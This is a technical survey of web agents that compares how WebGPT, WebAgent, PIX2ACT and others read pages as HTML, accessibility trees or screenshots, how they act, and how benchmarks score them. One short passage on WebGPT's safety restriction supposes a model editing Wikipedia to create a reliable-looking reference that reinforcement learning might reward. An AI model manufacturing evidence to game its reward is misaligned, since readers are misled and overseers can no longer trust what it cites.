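# Web agents that read screenshots or HTML: WebGPT, WebGUM, PIX2ACT, WebAgent and SeeAct compared

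## What a web agent sees, how it acts and how it is scored

A web agent is a model that carries out an instruction in a browser, such as forwarding an email or renting a truck. It observes a page, issues an action such as a click, and observes the page again. A web page exists as both code and a picture, so the agent's developers must decide whether to give the model one or both. Of five systems published between December 2021 and January 2024, WebGPT and WebAgent give the model only text, PIX2ACT gives it only pixels, and WebGUM and SeeAct give it both text and pictures. It is hard to judge from their published scores how much the picture helps without knowing what each kind of input contains, what resources it requires, and what each score measures.

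### The loop

Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, the paper that introduced SeeAct, write the agent's choice at step t as

aₜ = π(sₜ, T, {a₁, …, aₜ₋₁})

where T is the task, sₜ is the observation (whatever the agent receives about the page at that step), the a's are actions, and π is the policy, meaning the model plus the instructions around it. The browser executes aₜ, the page changes, and the agent receives sₜ₊₁. The loop ends when the model issues a stop action or uses up its steps. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, a recent comparison of input formats, allow 15.

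In this formula, the agent has a record of its past actions but not of the pages it saw earlier. Other designs handle history differently. The model in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) starts every step with a fresh prompt, in which the only trace of earlier steps is a written summary. If the model read a price two pages ago, that price is lost unless the summary includes it.

### One form as HTML, DOM, accessibility tree and screenshot

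Take a page with a text box labelled "Name" and a Submit button, and an instruction to enter "Agustina" and press Submit. MiniWoB++, a benchmark of small practice pages, has a task of almost exactly this kind, which its maintainer documents in the Farama Foundation's *enter-text*. HTML is the code that describes the page's content and structure, and a model reads it as ordinary text:

```
<label for="name">Name</label>
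<input id="name" type="text">
<button>Submit</button>
```

The browser builds the DOM (document object model) from this code. The DOM is a live tree of page elements, and scripts can change it while the page is open: a script that adds an error message under the box alters the DOM and leaves the HTML that the server sent as it was. MiniWoB++ passes each visible element to the agent as a record with a reference number, a parent, a tag, any text, and a position and size on the screen, according to the Farama Foundation's *Observation Space*. With made-up positions, and with most fields left out, the form looks like this:

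```
ref 1  body        parent 0
ref 2  label       parent 1  text "Name"
ref 3  input_text  parent 1  value ""       left 10  top 60  width 120  height 20
ref 4  button      parent 1  text "Submit"  left 10  top 90  width 64   height 20
```

A language model needs text as input, so developers usually convert the DOM back to HTML before the model reads it. For this reason, *Beyond Pixels* (Schiepanski and Piël, 2025) can refer to HTML as DOM snapshots, and much of the literature uses "DOM" and "HTML" loosely.

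From the DOM the browser derives a shorter text tree for screen readers, the accessibility tree. Its entries have a name, a description, a role and a state, as MDN's *Accessibility tree* explains. In the notation of Vitest's *ARIA snapshots*, documentation for a software-testing tool, the two controls come out as:

```
- textbox "Name"
- button "Submit"
```

The box has a name here only because the HTML ties the label to it. If the developer had left out the `for` attribute, the tree would contain a textbox with no name. *Building Browser Agents*, a 2025 paper on agent architecture, reports that this defect is common because many production sites were built without the extra work needed to meet the accessibility guidelines.

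A screenshot of the form is a grid of colour values. A MiniWoB++ page measures 160 by 210 pixels, so its screenshot has 33,600 pixels with three values each. A vision model cuts the grid into patches and converts them into visual tokens, which serve the same purpose as the word fragments (text tokens) that a language model reads. The grid doesn't mark the Submit button as a numbered element, so the model has to recognise a rectangle with a word in it as something to press. The screenshot does include the content of photographs, which HTML usually reduces to a file name and perhaps a caption, and it shows the layout directly. It leaves out the addresses behind links and, normally, anything below the bottom edge of the window.

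Agents still choose among these inputs. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), a benchmark of changing website designs, offers HTML, accessibility trees, screenshots and a hybrid called set-of-mark, which is a screenshot with a numbered label on each element.

### The same click as an element action and as a coordinate action

An element action names a page element by its identifier, so pressing Submit is `click(4)`. A coordinate action names a point on the screen, so the same press is `click(42, 100)`, the middle of the button in the listing above. MiniWoB++ supports both forms. The Farama Foundation's *Action Space* also describes how to make coordinates easier to predict by dividing the screen into bins and clicking in the middle of the chosen one. *From Pixels to UI Actions* (Shaw, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) uses 32 bins on each axis for PIX2ACT on this benchmark, which makes each bin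 5 pixels wide and about 6.6 high. The click on Submit lands in column 8, row 15 (counting from zero), well inside the button. A target much smaller than a bin might be impossible to hit.

Element actions are exact if the element exists. If a model produces an identifier that is not on the page, MiniWoB++ does nothing and the step is wasted. Coordinates work on anything visible and allow dragging. *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022) notes that many MiniWoB++ tasks need clicks or drags that element actions cannot express. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) gives some indication of how many. Its agent could only click elements and type strings from the instruction, and Liu, Guu and colleagues kept 40 of the 80 tasks in the original MiniWoB. The number of discarded tasks somewhat overstates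 the limitation, since many of them required special reasoning, such as computing the angle between two lines.

What the agent sees and how it acts are separate choices. For example, SeeAct plans from a screenshot but acts on HTML elements. If two agents differ in both, we cannot attribute the gap between their scores to vision alone.

Grounding turns an intended action described in words into the exact element or point to act on. Zheng and colleagues represent a finished action as a triple of element, operation and value, here (button 4, Click, none). The model first writes something like "click the Submit button". They found that simple string parsing recovers the operation and value from such a sentence reasonably well. The hard part is identifying the element. The form has only one candidate, but on a results page with twenty identical "Add to cart" buttons, the sentence may not determine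 which one the model meant. To measure how good the plans are on their own, researchers can have a human do the grounding, which is called oracle grounding.

Enomoto and colleagues define grounding errors more narrowly, counting only actions that the browser cannot execute. They therefore don't count a click on a button that works but is the wrong one.

### What each input costs

Zheng and colleagues argue for screenshots with the example of a page with 423 HTML elements, which takes 186,490 text tokens as raw HTML and 1,445 visual tokens as an image, a ratio of about 129 to 1. This example is extreme, as the averages across the training split of their dataset are 128,827 text tokens and 4,240 visual tokens, or about 30 to 1. They also counted the example's text tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer, which breaks code into more pieces than later tokenizers do.

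Cleaning the HTML affects its token count far more than the choice of tokenizer does. Gur, Furuta and colleagues (2023), in *A Real-World WebAgent with Planning, Long Context Understanding, and Program Synthesis*, removed irrelevant tags such as scripts and metadata and kept the attributes an agent needs, which left 7,000 to 14,000 tokens per real page. That is roughly two or three times as many as for the average screenshot above. The comparison is rough because the pages differ, but most of the 30-to-1 gap evidently comes from text that agents didn't need to read.

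| Pages | HTML with little or no cleaning | Shorter text version | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, one example page | 186,490 | – | 1,445 |
| Zheng and colleagues, training split | 128,827 | – | 4,240 |
| Gur and colleagues, real sites | – | 7,000–14,000 | – |
| Schiepanski and Piël, 52 page snapshots | about 140,000 | about 21,000 | about 3,800, with labels |
| Enomoto and colleagues, workplace software | 56,653 | 6,720 (accessibility tree) | about 730 on top of the tree |

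The figures for Schiepanski and Piël come from percentages of a 128,000-token context window, the maximum input of the model they used. Raw pages averaged 109% of that limit, and 42% of them exceeded it.

Cleaning a page can remove the element that the agent needs. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used simple rules to reduce the average page from 1,135 elements to 580. The needed element survived in 94.7% of cases in the training data, so in about one step out of twenty it was missing from the model's input.

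Some current guidance for developers ranks the two input sizes the other way round. Playwright's *Snapshots*, documentation for a browser-automation tool, rates accessibility trees as small inputs and screenshots as large ones, and Kulikowski and More give similar advice in *Build agent-friendly websites*, on Google's web.dev site. This is plausible for a small page, such as the to-do list in Playwright's own example, whose whole tree fits in about a dozen lines. But on the workplace pages used by Enomoto and colleagues, adding a screenshot raised the input by only about a tenth. Whether text or a screenshot takes more input depends on the page and the text format.

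In 2023 the average real page, even after cleaning, exceeded the input length of most language models, as Gur and colleagues pointed out. Models with million-token windows can now take raw HTML, but this is still expensive, and irrelevant text may distract the model.

### The benchmarks and what they count

Three benchmarks recur in this literature, although no single one covers all five systems, and WebGPT uses none of them.

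MiniWoB++ is a set of over a hundred small synthetic tasks, such as ticking the named checkboxes or forwarding an email in a toy inbox. Liu and colleagues built it in 2018 as an extension of the earlier MiniWoB. A program generates each page from a random seed, so every task has many variants. Pages are tiny, and Deng and colleagues counted 28 elements per page on average. The environment gives a reward at the end of an episode, usually +1 for success and −1 for failure, and the success rate is the share of episodes that earn +1. The PIX2ACT paper instead reports the mean reward, rescaled to 0–100. The two measures agree on tasks that are simply passed or failed but differ on tasks with partial credit.

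WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million products taken from Amazon and 12,087 written instructions. The agent has to search, pick a product, set options such as size or colour, and buy. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, define the reward for a purchase as

r = r_type × (matching attributes + matching options + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (required attributes + required options + 1)

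where r_type lowers the reward for a plainly different kind of product. Suppose a customer wants sneakers that are waterproof and soft-soled, in black and blue, for under 90 dollars. An agent that buys waterproof black-and-blue sneakers for 80 dollars with hard soles satisfies three conditions out of four and earns 0.75. The task score is the average reward times 100, while the success rate counts only purchases with a reward of exactly 1. These sneakers therefore add 75 points to the one and nothing to the other.

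The score can be much higher than the success rate, which is the share of customers who got what they asked for. A fixed rule that pastes the whole instruction into the search box and buys the first result scores 45.6, with a success rate of 9.6%. The best model in the original paper scored 62.4, with a success rate of 28.7%, and human experts scored 82.1, with a success rate of 59.6%. The model thus reached about three quarters of the experts' score but only about half their success rate.

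Mind2Web replaces the simulation with recordings. Crowdworkers carried out 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, in a little over seven actions each on average, and Deng and colleagues stored the pages along with the actions. At each step the agent receives the stored page and the correct history up to that point, and has to predict the next action. The metrics are:

- **Element accuracy**: whether the agent chose an acceptable element.
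- **Operation F1**: the word-level overlap between the predicted operation, including any typed text, and the recorded one. "Type new york city" against a recorded "type new york" gets 0.86.
- **Step success rate**: the share of steps on which both the element and the operation are right. The example just given would fail.
- **Task success rate**: the share of whole tasks completed, which in Mind2Web means that every step succeeded.

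The last of these measures is strict. The best step success rate in the original paper was 52.0%, on new tasks from websites seen in training, but the same model completed only 5.2% of those tasks. If steps succeeded independently at that rate, the model would have completed less than 1% of the tasks, so its errors must cluster in some tasks. The test sets also include websites and subject areas absent from training, where step success fell to just under 40%.

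Mind2Web's pages are recordings, so an agent that takes a different but valid route to the goal gets no credit for it, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with one person's path, which is related to competence but not the same as it.

### Training and prompting

Behavioural cloning is supervised learning on recorded demonstrations, in which the model learns to output the action the demonstrator took for each observation. It needs no trial and error on live sites, where a wrong attempt might lock an account or send an email to the wrong person. But demonstrations cover only a small part of what an agent can run into. Liu and colleagues saw agents that had begun with behavioural cloning press Submit before ticking all the required boxes. They suggest a likely cause is that every demonstration includes pressing Submit, while the boxes vary. Training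 can continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and learns from the resulting rewards, and this sometimes corrects such habits.

In-context learning guides a model with instructions and examples in the prompt, without changing its weights. Deng and colleagues, for instance, gave GPT-4 three worked examples. The examples take up input space that the page also needs. Furuta, Lee and colleagues (2023) observe in *Multimodal Web Navigation with Instruction-Finetuned Foundation Models* that such agents tend to run out of space on tasks with long HTML, such as booking a flight.

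### The five systems

Two of the five, WebGPT and WebAgent, use no images.

- **WebGPT** (December 2021) is older than the others by about a year and a half, and it represents the position that an agent can search and read the web as plain text.
- **WebGUM** (May 2023) represents the position that a model should receive the HTML and the screenshot together.
- **PIX2ACT** (2023) represents the opposite extreme from WebGPT, an agent with nothing but pixels to go on and only mouse and keyboard actions to issue.
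- **WebAgent** (July 2023) represents the position that text is enough for real websites if one model condenses the HTML and another writes programs to act on it.
- **SeeAct** (January 2024) represents a division of labour in which a large multimodal model plans from the screenshot and the HTML serves to locate the element.

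## WebGPT and WebAgent read the page as text

Giving an agent only text makes use of what language models already do well, since they learn from enormous amounts of writing, much of it from the web. A good part of what a user wants from a page, such as a price, an address, or the label on a button, is already there as words in the code, whereas a model given a screenshot has to recover those words from pixels. WebGPT and WebAgent both rest on this reasoning. WebGPT reduces each page to something like a plain article and uses it to answer questions, while WebAgent keeps the HTML and uses it to operate websites.

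### One page through WebGPT's browser

WebGPT is a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, fine-tuned to research open-ended questions. Most of the questions come from ELI5, a dataset built from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Nakano and colleagues illustrate the system with someone who wants to train the local crows to bring gifts. The model searches, picks a result, and a script fetches the HTML of that page. Suppose the page contains these lines, which are made up:

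```
<nav>Home | Photos | Shop</nav>
<p>Crows recognise <a href="https://birds.example/faces">human faces</a>.</p>
<img src="crow7.jpg" alt="Crow with a bottle cap">
<img src="crow8.jpg">
<p>One garden of 90 m<sup>2</sup> drew six birds.</p>
```

Readability.js, a Mozilla library that finds the main article on a page, drops the menu. The script then numbers the links, replaces each image with its alt text (the description that a site's author can attach for readers who can't see the picture), and marks the superscript with a caret. A program called html2text turns what is left into plain text. The model receives roughly this:

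```
Crows recognise {0 | human faces | birds.example}.
[Image: Crow with a bottle cap]
[Image]
One garden of 90 m^2 drew six birds.
```

This listing marks links with braces, but the real system uses a rare kind of bracket so that the model can't mistake ordinary page text for a link. The second photograph has no alt text, so the text shows only that a picture was there. How much of the visual content reaches the model therefore depends on how carefully the site's author described the images.

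The browser extracts the text from PDFs and gives the model an error message for any other file it can't convert to text. To keep the model from finding and copying somebody else's answer, Nakano and colleagues also removed links to Reddit and Quora and blocked pages that shared a run of ten words with the question or its reference answer.

### Ten commands and a written memory

The model sees the part of the page around its current scroll position and replies with one of ten commands.

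| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search, with a query | Sends the query to Bing and shows the results |
| Clicked on link, with a number | Opens the link |
| Find in page, with some text | Scrolls to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote, with some text | Saves the passage as a reference, if the page contains it |
| Scrolled down, Scrolled up | Moves one to three screens |
| Top, Back | Returns to the start of the page, or to the previous page |
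| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts writing |
| End: Nonsense or Controversial | Stops without an answer |

If the model writes anything else, the browser ignores it but still counts it as an action. In the evaluations, the model could take at most 100 actions.

At each step, the model's only input is the written summary. In the crow example, this consists of the question, the passages quoted so far, a list of past actions, the title of the current page, the scroll position, the visible text and the number of actions left. The model has searched, opened an article, quoted from it and gone back, which leaves 96 actions. It is back at the search results, and the only part of the article still in its input is the quoted passage. The quotes therefore serve as the model's memory as well as its evidence. The browser saves a quote only if the words occur on the page (ignoring capitals and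 spacing), so the model can't store invented text.

Browsing ends when the model issues an end command, runs out of actions or reaches the limit on the total length of quotes. The model then receives the question and the quotes, but not the pages they came from, and writes an answer.

### What the training added

GPT-3 had not been trained on these commands, so Nakano and colleagues first collected 6,209 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser. They trained the model to repeat these people's commands, a method called behavioural cloning. They then collected 21,548 comparisons. For each one, a person read two answers to the same question, checked the claims against the references and chose the better answer. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, so the dataset took about 5,000 hours to collect.

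The comparisons served to train a reward model, which gives an answer a numerical score. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

so a lead of one point corresponds to a preference of about 73%. The best version of WebGPT, with 175 billion parameters, researches and answers each question 64 times and returns the answer with the highest score. Labellers preferred these selected answers to single answers from the cloned model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model was less effective, at 58%, and added little when combined with the selection. Nakano and colleagues suggest one reason is that the web is unpredictable. With 64 attempts the model can visit many more sites, and the reward model can judge what turned up in hindsight.

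Labellers preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. A model that only imitated the demonstrators would not be expected to exceed 50%, so the human feedback appears to have helped. In a second test, new labellers with much shorter instructions preferred WebGPT's answers, with citations removed, to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the 56%, because Reddit answers have a recognisable style and it is hard to check whether an answer is true without references.

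Nakano and colleagues measured more directly what reading the web contributed in a smaller experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer trivia questions, once with WebGPT's output in the prompt and once without. Accuracy rose from 58.7% without the output to 69.5% with it. On questions that did not overlap with the training set, it rose from 39.0% to 52.4%.

WebGPT did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to elicit popular misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. It beat GPT-3 but fell short of people, partly because it sometimes quoted unreliable sources, according to OpenAI's announcement.

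### Why question answering is an easy case for text

The text-only model beat human demonstrators who had no pictures either, so the 56% doesn't show what pictures would have added. The demonstrators worked in a browser that displayed essentially the same information as the model's and offered the same actions.

Screenshots would probably have made little difference on this task. One test question is why society decided that certain words are "bad". The answer and the evidence from web pages are both written in sentences, and the model can only save evidence by quoting text. A model given screenshots of the same pages would mostly read the same paragraphs. Pictures might matter for a question about what a bird looks like or how a graph has changed, but a system that must answer in prose with textual quotes isn't a good test of that.

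WebGPT also can't fill in forms, because none of its ten commands lets it type into a page or press a button. It can search Bing, but only through a programming interface. Nakano and colleagues discuss this restriction as a matter of safety. A model that could fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and reinforcement learning might reward it for doing so. The restriction makes sense for a research assistant, but it rules out most of what the other four systems attempt, such as booking a flight or buying shoes.

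Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Task-oriented Dialogue Models Automate Real-world Scenarios in the Wild?*, took WebGPT as an inspiration for assistants that would operate ordinary web and mobile interfaces, but they objected that its specially built environment doesn't scale to the variety of interfaces people use. They also note that flattening a page into a text sequence may discard how its elements nest, and that some information, such as the product details in an advertisement, exists only in images.

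Better text can fix the first of these problems, because HTML already records the nesting and WebGPT's conversion discarded it. Lee and colleagues describe an early step toward keeping the structure, an open-source project called natbot. It listed a page's links, buttons and text boxes for GPT-3 and let it click and type, but the list had no hierarchy. The second problem is harder, because rearranging the code can't recover words that appear only in a picture.

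### WebAgent divides the work between two models

Gur and colleagues identified three obstacles to building an agent that could use real websites. Real pages are very long, general-purpose models have little specific training in HTML, and no one can list in advance every action a site might require. WebAgent addresses these obstacles by combining two language models. HTML-T5, which has up to 3 billion parameters, reads the page, and Flan-U-PaLM, which has 540 billion, writes code.

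Suppose a user asks for a two-bedroom house in New York for at most $7,500. HTML-T5 first produces the sub-instruction to go to the real estate site, and Flan-U-PaLM writes a short program that opens it. From then on, each step has the same parts:

1. HTML-T5 reads the user's instruction, the earlier sub-instructions and the raw HTML of the current page.
2. It writes the next sub-instruction and the reference numbers of the elements that this sub-instruction concerns.
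3. The system cuts out the HTML around those elements.
4. Flan-U-PaLM receives the sub-instruction and the snippet and writes a Python program.
5. Selenium, a library for controlling browsers, runs the program, and the page changes.

The process repeats until HTML-T5 predicts the end of the episode or the agent runs out of steps. Gur and colleagues call HTML-T5's second task summarisation, although the model copies pieces of the page without rephrasing them.

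Say that the agent has opened the price menu and the next sub-instruction is to type 7500 into the maximum rent. The snippet might contain an input box with the reference number 214. Following the pattern of the programs that Gur and colleagues print, Flan-U-PaLM would write something like this:

```
# Type in 7500 into max rent
box = driver.find_element(By.CSS_SELECTOR, '[data-ref="214"]')
box.clear()
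box.send_keys("7500")
```

The first line repeats the sub-instruction as a comment. The second finds the element by its number, the third empties the box in case it already holds a value, and the fourth types. This is an element action, but a program can do more than a fixed list of clicks and keystrokes. One example in the paper scrolls a particular panel by 200 pixels to reveal more housing types, which would be impossible if the agent could only "click" and "type".

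This job may not require the 540-billion-parameter model. When Gur and colleagues replaced it with the publicly available gpt-3.5-turbo, success on one of their test sites stayed at 80%. A 62-billion-parameter version of the original reached 60%, and one with 8 billion couldn't write working programs.

### How HTML-T5 reads a long page

A language model of this type uses attention, a mechanism by which each token draws information from other tokens. In its ordinary form every token attends to every other, so the cost grows with the square of the input's length. *LongT5* (2021), an extension of Google's T5 model to long inputs, introduced the cheaper pattern that Gur and colleagues adopted. Each token attends to its neighbours and to a set of global tokens, each of which summarises a block of the input. As *Document-Level Abstractive Summarization* (2022) puts it, the cost falls from the order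 of n × n to

n × (r + n/k)

with n standing for the number of input tokens, r for the size of the local neighbourhood and k for the number of tokens in a block. HTML-T5 looks 127 tokens in each direction and uses blocks of 16. With an input of 16,000 tokens, each token attends to about 255 near ones and 1,000 summaries, roughly a thirteenth of what full attention would require.

Gur and colleagues argue that the pattern also suits HTML. A tag's attributes are right beside it, so local attention can connect them, while the global tokens carry information about the larger branches of the page. They fine-tuned small models on 12,000 MiniWoB++ demonstrations with inputs of up to 4,096 tokens. A Flan-T5 with full attention reached 35.3% success, a LongT5 with local attention 44.0%, and a LongT5 with local and global attention 53.6%. Flan-T5 and LongT5 were pre-trained differently, so some of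 the first gap may not be due to attention. The second gap, of almost ten points, is better evidence because both models are LongT5s.

The other change was to the pre-training task. T5 learns by filling in hidden stretches of text, a method called denoising. These stretches usually average three tokens, which works for English prose. In HTML, three tokens may be only `id=` or the end of a tag, which a model can guess without understanding the page. A stretch of eight might cover `type="submit">`, which is a clue to what the element does. Gur and colleagues used a mixture of stretches averaging 8 and 64 tokens, hiding 15% of the text in all.

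They trained the model on 3.41 million HTML fragments from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages. They kept only the code surrounding labels that have a `for` attribute, like the "Name" label in the previous section's form, because such labels tie words to the controls they describe. The smallest HTML-T5 scored 57.0% on MiniWoB++, against 53.8% for the same architecture without the HTML training. Adding the usual three-token stretches back into the training mixture lowered the score to 55.4%. These gains are modest, but the paper reports that the HTML training added 6.7 points at 3 billion parameters.

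### A script teaches the planner

HTML-T5 still needed examples of how to plan on real sites, and having people annotate every sub-instruction, snippet and program would have been slow. Gur and colleagues instead generated the examples with a method they call self-experience supervision.

Gur and colleagues began with templates, such as a request for the nth cycling or driving route from one place to another, and filled the blanks at random. A hand-written parser split each request into sub-instructions, and regular expressions (text search patterns) picked out the matching elements in the page's HTML. Flan-U-PaLM wrote the programs, and Selenium ran them on the live site. The researchers then discarded episodes with obvious failures, such as a crashed program or a page with the wrong kind of URL. They fine-tuned HTML-T5 on the remaining episodes: 260 for a real estate site, 230 for a social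 media site and 410 for a map site.

This is behavioural cloning with a script as the main demonstrator. The filter also doesn't establish that an episode fulfilled the request, because Gur and colleagues had no automatic way to check that on real sites. HTML-T5 learns to produce the script's plans and selections from the page itself, presumably with more tolerance for variation than the script had. The method saves a great deal of annotation, but somebody has to write the templates and rules, and a new kind of site would probably need new ones.

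### Results on three real sites

A search on the real estate site takes about 20 steps, most of them on one complicated form. Tasks on the social media site take about 10 steps across at least four pages, and the agent has to choose the right links. Tasks on the map site are the easiest of the three, with short plans and few page changes.

Gur and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced ones. In the first, Flan-U-PaLM works alone. It writes its whole plan before seeing how the pages respond, and regular expressions select the HTML it reads. The other two each add one of HTML-T5's skills. The table gives the success rate and, in parentheses, the average percentage of requested attributes that the agent satisfied.

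| Version | Real estate | Social media | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-U-PaLM alone | 10% (55.3) | 20% (25.0) | 10% (51.3) |
| With trained planning | 50% (79.5) | 20% (38.3) | 30% (73.8) |
| With trained summarisation | 0% (45.7) | 25% (62.1) | 15% (46.3) |
| With both (WebAgent) | 65% (87.6) | 70% (85.8) | 80% (93.8) |

On the real estate site, most of the improvement came with the planner. On the other two sites, neither planning nor selecting HTML snippets helped much alone, but together they raised success by 50 and 70 percentage points. This would make sense if a step fails whenever either the plan or the snippet is wrong. For example, the code writer can't carry out a plan to open a forum's newest thread if it receives the HTML for a different link.

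With trained planning alone, 57% of the failures on the map site came from extracting the wrong HTML. With the complete WebAgent, planning errors caused the largest share of failures on every site, at 70% on real estate and 50% on each of the other two. On the map site, it sometimes confused the starting point with the destination. Bad programs caused 20% to 33% of failures, and bad extraction caused 10% to 25%. These percentages are based on few cases, since WebAgent failed only 7, 6 and 4 tasks on the three sites.

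The analysis also has no category for errors caused by information the model couldn't see. If HTML-T5 chose the wrong button because only an icon identified the right one, the mistake would count as a planning or extraction error. Missing images could therefore have caused some of the planning errors, which were the most common kind, though a screenshot probably wouldn't stop the model from confusing the start of a route with its end.

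### What sixty tasks can establish

Each percentage in the table comes from 20 instructions. WebAgent's 65% on the real estate site is 13 successes out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 82%. Its 16 successes out of 20 on the map site have an interval of about 58% to 92%. These intervals overlap considerably, so the results don't establish that WebAgent is better on the map site. We also can't be confident that trained summarisation helped on the real estate site, where there were 13 successes with it and 10 without it. But across all three sites, WebAgent completed 43 of 60 tasks and Flan-U-PaLM alone completed 8, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

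The instructions are also less varied than one might expect from 20 of them. All the real estate searches are for homes in California. Three of the social media tasks ask for the first new thread in the same forum, in slightly different words. Many of the map tasks closely follow the wording of the example training template that Gur and colleagues give.

HTML-T5 was fine-tuned on hundreds of episodes from the test sites, while Flan-U-PaLM working alone had only a prompt. WebAgent's lead may therefore come from splitting the work between specialised models, from this training, or from both, and the experiment doesn't separate them. A single model fine-tuned on the same episodes would have been a useful control. Gur and colleagues say that training on real sites is essential for the planner, and they expect the method to extend across the internet only with enough data.

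Three sites are also a small sample of the web. Xue, Qi and colleagues, who introduced the later benchmark Online-Mind2Web, argue that evaluating web agents accurately requires realistic tasks on a wide range of real websites. They warn that reported scores may make current agents look more capable than they are.

No version of WebAgent received images, which is the main limitation of its results as evidence about vision. Its 80% success rate on the map site shows that an agent can often complete these tasks from HTML, but not whether screenshots would have prevented any of the four failures or reduced the training the planner needed. The name "map" is also slightly misleading, because most of the tasks ask for something like the second cycling route between two places, which the agent can pick from a list of options without looking at the map.

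### HTML-T5 beyond the three sites

The broader evidence for text comes from tests of HTML-T5 without the code writer. On Mind2Web, the benchmark of recorded tasks from 137 websites, Gur and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version on the training set and compared it with the models Deng and colleagues had tested.

| Step success rate on Mind2Web | New tasks | New websites | New subject areas |
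|---|---|---|---|
| HTML-T5 | 57.8% | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| Flan-T5, fine-tuned | 52.0% | 38.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 36.2% | 30.1% | 26.4% |

HTML-T5 led in all three columns, and by the most in subject areas absent from training, which is some evidence that its skill isn't confined to the sites it was trained on. It still completed only 10.3% of whole tasks on familiar websites and about 5% elsewhere. It also didn't have to read entire pages, because Gur and colleagues reused the shortlists of candidate elements that Deng and colleagues had prepared. HTML-T5 therefore couldn't select an element that was missing from the shortlist.

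A further test on WebSRC, a benchmark of questions about static pages, suggests that cutting pages into snippets lowers accuracy only slightly. HTML-T5 and Flan-U-PaLM together gave the exact answer 75.5% of the time, against 76.9% when Gur and colleagues supplied snippets guaranteed to contain it. But the pair did worse than earlier specialised models on questions about tables. A cell's meaning depends on its row and column, and a snippet can easily leave out the headings. Gur and colleagues anticipated this problem and gave the model the beginning of the HTML for these questions instead of a snippet, but that evidently didn't solve it.

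On MiniWoB++, a benchmark of small practice pages, HTML-T5 reached 67.1% on 56 tasks after training on 12,000 human demonstrations. (The paper's task-by-task list averages 65.5%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) The previous best model trained the same way had reached 48.4%. With 347,000 demonstrations that an earlier agent had generated, HTML-T5 reached 85.6%, while a Flan-T5 almost four times its size reached 79.0%.

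That last version of HTML-T5, which doesn't see the page, succeeded every time at identifying a shape and at clicking a named colour, and 96% of the time at choosing an item from a pie-shaped menu. The practice pages draw their shapes and colours with code, so the answers to these seemingly visual tasks are presumably available as text. The model failed every time at picking out the shades of a colour, but it also did badly at tasks where sight seems less important, succeeding 16% of the time at choosing a date from a calendar and 7% of the time at setting a number with small up and down buttons.

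Many of the remaining failures came from a shortage of examples. Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues noticed in *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (2023) that the 347,000 demonstrations included few from the hardest tasks, because the agent that generated them had seldom succeeded there. They added 77,000 episodes covering 16 tasks, and success rose from 85.6% to 94.1%. Removing some of the surplus episodes from easy tasks raised it to 95.2%, slightly above the human figure of 93.5%. The resulting model, HTML-T5++, still reads only HTML, so the training data explained much more of the ten-point gap on these pages than the lack of a screenshot did.

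Furuta and colleagues then tested the same model on 50 longer tasks, each made by joining two to eight of the small ones with phrases such as "and then". The agent might have to tick some boxes, enter a password and close a dialog. Its success rate fell to 61.5%. The rate for text agents built on prompted GPT models fell much further, from 94.0% to 24.9%. Performance dropped again when the instructions listed the steps out of order. Longer, fuller pages may account for some of the overall decline, but reordering the instructions doesn't change the work on the page, so at least that further drop comes from difficulty in following the instructions.

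## PIX2ACT acts from pixels alone

PIX2ACT receives a screenshot and returns mouse and keyboard actions, much as a person at a computer would, without reading the page's code. Shaw and colleagues built it to find out whether an agent could work this way, and their results suggest that it can if the model has already learned to read web pages from screenshots. On MiniWoB++, it scored close to the 95.2% reached by HTML-T5++, which reads HTML but not screenshots, though the two were tested on somewhat different sets of tasks.

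### The case for ignoring the code

Shaw and colleagues point out that a page's structured code isn't always available, citing script-heavy web applications, closed-off environments that limit access to the DOM, and mobile apps, which often hide their structure from other programs. Even when an agent can get the code, it may be obfuscated or may not match what is on the screen. For example, a pop-up can cover a button that is present in the HTML.

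People use applications through the screen, mouse and keyboard, without reading the code. They quickly learn a new application if its interface looks familiar, whatever technology lies behind it. An agent with the same inputs and actions could in principle do the same. It could also learn more directly from recordings of people's clicks and keystrokes, which someone would first have to translate for an agent with its own special commands.

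This argument is weaker for ordinary websites, where the browser needs the code to display the page. Shaw and colleagues accept that text is useful when it is available, especially because it lets an agent draw on what large language models know. But unreliable structure remains a concern. *OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, supplies only screenshots, partly because accessibility trees can be inaccurate or missing.

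### CC-Net lost most of its ability without the DOM

Earlier evidence on pixels was discouraging. *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* presented CC-Net, a DeepMind agent that received both the DOM and the screenshot and acted with a mouse and keyboard. For its training data, 77 people recorded over 2.4 million demonstrations of the 104 tasks in MiniWoB++ in about 6,300 hours. DeepMind trained the agent on these with behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning at the same time, and it matched the average human score.

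Removing the DOM cut performance by 75%. Removing the screenshot cut it much less, so text seems to matter far more than vision.

However, MiniWoB++ makes the DOM unusually informative. CC-Net didn't need the screenshot even on tasks with drawn shapes and lines, and its developers found that the DOM described those drawings cleanly. They didn't expect this to be true of computer tasks in general. They had the resources to train only one agent per condition, so the 75% is a rough figure.

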